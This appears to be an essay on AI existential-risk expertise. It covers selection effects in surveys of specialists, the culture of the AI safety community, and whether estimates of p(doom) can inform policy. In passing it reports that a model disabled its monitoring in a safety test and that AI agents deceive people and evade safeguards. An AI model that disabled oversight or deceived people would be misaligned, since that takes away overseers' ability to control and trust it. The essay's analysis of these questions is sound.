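Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who also studied physics and computational neuroscience, but he has no contributory expertise in machine learning. Popular Science contrasted him with "genuine" AI researchers in 2015. The contrast was fair for questions such as how soon a machine could match a person, but less fair for the orthogonality thesis, a central claim of *Superintelligence*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If that is true, greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make a machine kind. This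 is a claim about goals and reasoning, which a philosopher is at least as qualified as an engineer to assess.

Bostrom's arguments about how fast an AI might improve itself, by contrast, are about computer science and economics, where his authority depends on whether he has acquired interactional expertise. Somebody could repeat Collins's test by asking Bostrom and a machine-learning researcher the same technical questions, but nobody seems to have done so. Passing would show that he understands the field, though not that his forecasts are right.

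### The circularity problem

Surveying only people who have studied AI risk closely would exclude those judging outside their expertise, but many of the people left studied it because they already thought it was serious, which raises their average estimate of the risk. People who thought it was silly never studied it, so their lower average may come from ignorance. No group's average is therefore both informed and free of this selection effect.

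Selection alone can produce a large gap between specialists' estimates of AI risk and those of other researchers. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 900 put it at 1%. Fifty of the worried researchers and ten of the others become specialists in AI risk, and all keep their original estimates. The specialists' average is about 17%, while the average for everyone else is about 2%. A newspaper could accurately report that those who have studied the danger rate it more than eight times as high as those who haven't, even though studying it changed no one's estimate.

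Other fields show similar patterns. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. It seems likelier that believers are drawn to the subject than that studying the arguments leads philosophers to believe.

Defenders of the specialists can reply that people choose most careers because they think the subject matters. Nobody discounts an oncologist's survival estimates because she chose medicine after a relative died of cancer. That is true, but the oncologist can check her estimates against thousands of patients, which corrects any initial bias. AI risk specialists have no such record for extinction, so their initial beliefs can persist through years of study.

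A better reply is that some people became worried after they were already experts. Bengio changed his mind after 2015, and neither he nor Hinton took up neural networks out of fear of superintelligence, so self-selection into AI safety can't explain their concern. But a few famous cases don't show whether experts more often become more worried or less. Finding out would require also counting those who became less worried, who get less press coverage.

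The sceptics' best defence is that a person can reasonably stop reading an argument at the first step they find implausible. The economist Philip Trammell made this point in a 2019 essay, *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* Suppose 1,000 people start reading a ten-step argument for AI risk, and at each step a fifth of those remaining reject it and stop. About 107 accept every step and finish. They can truthfully say that everyone who finished the argument agrees with it and that none of the critics finished it. But the other 893 each rejected a step they had read, and some may have been experts on that step.

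This defence applies only to researchers who began studying the arguments and had a reason to stop. It doesn't cover those who never studied them, or who rejected a crude version they had seen in a film. Some sceptics, such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up study, don't need the defence because they studied the arguments at length and remained unconcerned.

A funder could test whether studying the arguments changes researchers' views, apart from any difference in who chooses to study them. It could pick 200 machine-learning researchers at random, pay them enough that nearly all accept, and have them spend a month on the best arguments from both sides. Comparing their estimates before and after would show the effect of the study itself.

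The UN panel comes closer to this than most groups of experts, because the Secretary-General chose its members for broad expertise in AI and they then had to examine the evidence on AI's risks. But the members had volunteered, they covered many other topics, and the UN has published no record of what they believed beforehand.

### How the AI safety community built its authority

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examine how people come to count as experts. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single community, in which building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They study four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

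For example, a student might read about AI risk on a forum, and a careers adviser from the same community might suggest that she work on it. She wins a prize for an essay on the subject, joins a research organisation and publishes a forecast, which other members cite. After five years she has a publication record, an employer and a public profile, so a government looking for an expert on AI risk has good reason to invite her. Most of the people who judged her work shared her starting assumptions.

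Ahmed and colleagues add that members of the community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting influence on debates about AI. One of the International AI Safety Report's writers, for example, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. But the report's writers also include Kapoor, a critic of the community.

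A defender of the community could answer that every new field grows this way. Cancer researchers also have charities, conferences, prizes and a moral conviction that their subject matters, and so do the AI ethics scholars who criticise the safety community. Explaining how people came to hold a belief can't show that the belief is false. Ahmed and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but they consider the community's culture crucial to evaluating what its members say.

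Members of the AI safety community who share forums and funders may be echoing one another when they give estimates such as p(doom). These ties matter far less for results that outsiders can check. When a safety researcher reports that a model disabled its monitoring, a sceptic can rerun the test without knowing who paid for it.

Safety research has spread well beyond this community, as the counts of conference papers showed, but forecasts of extinction can't spread in quite the same way because nobody can replicate them.

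### Whether policy should use the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on forecasts of existential risk from AI. They considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing in history is similar enough to human extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, but they think expressing that as a probability makes a feeling look like a measurement.

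Forecasters often defend personal judgment by pointing to their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record of predicting ordinary events is little evidence of skill at estimating very rare ones. Experience would be slow to settle which forecaster is right. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, the first gives humanity a 90.4% chance of surviving the next ten years and the second gives it 99.9%. If humanity does survive, an observer who began evenly split between the two should be only about 52% confident in the second.

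Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because of the self-selection described above. Their last argument, a political one, is that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a small group's intuitions are not enough. They would still support policies that would be useful even if the risk turned out to be negligible, but they oppose restricting AI development based on these estimates.

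Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, is much more worried about AI than they are, but she has some sympathy for their position in *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026). She compares science to a court, which excludes hearsay even when it is probably true, because strict rules protect everyone from bias. She expects that loosening the link between science and policy would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to thoughtful AI regulation.

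Strict rules delay official conclusions. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus and 94 years before the first report of the UN's climate panel. Cotra concludes that a speculative argument can be correct, and that similar caution about AI has "a serious chance of getting us killed" because the technology changes faster than scientists can study it.

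Her example of the speed comes from METR's own work. In 2025 its researchers published a randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. Their attempt to repeat it with tools from later that year failed because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their normal tasks without AI.

The Arrhenius comparison is weaker support for her than it seems. People remember him because he turned out to be right, while many confident early warnings failed. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. Arrhenius had the mechanism right, but that was not enough to show how urgent the problem was. He expected the warming to be slow and mostly welcome, so a government that acted on his full forecast would have done nothing.

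Cotra's main proposal doesn't depend on the comparison. She hopes scientists can reach a consensus strong enough to support technical standards, and thinks AI's rapid progress may help because it keeps producing evidence. Researchers once debated whether anybody would connect AI agents to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and people now do both. Scientists can agree that agents deceive people and evade safeguards without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

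The official panels already work much like this. They describe how control could fail and what tests have found, but leave out p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor could support many of the resulting measures, such as independent testing and incident reporting, because these are useful even if extinction is very unlikely. But a long halt to frontier development would be a serious mistake if the danger were tiny and might be essential if it were large. A government deciding on a halt therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how likely catastrophe is, which neither panel has offered.

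The UN panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded. The panel's members could publish their individual estimates in the report, with reasons, or at least state where they disagree about loss of control.
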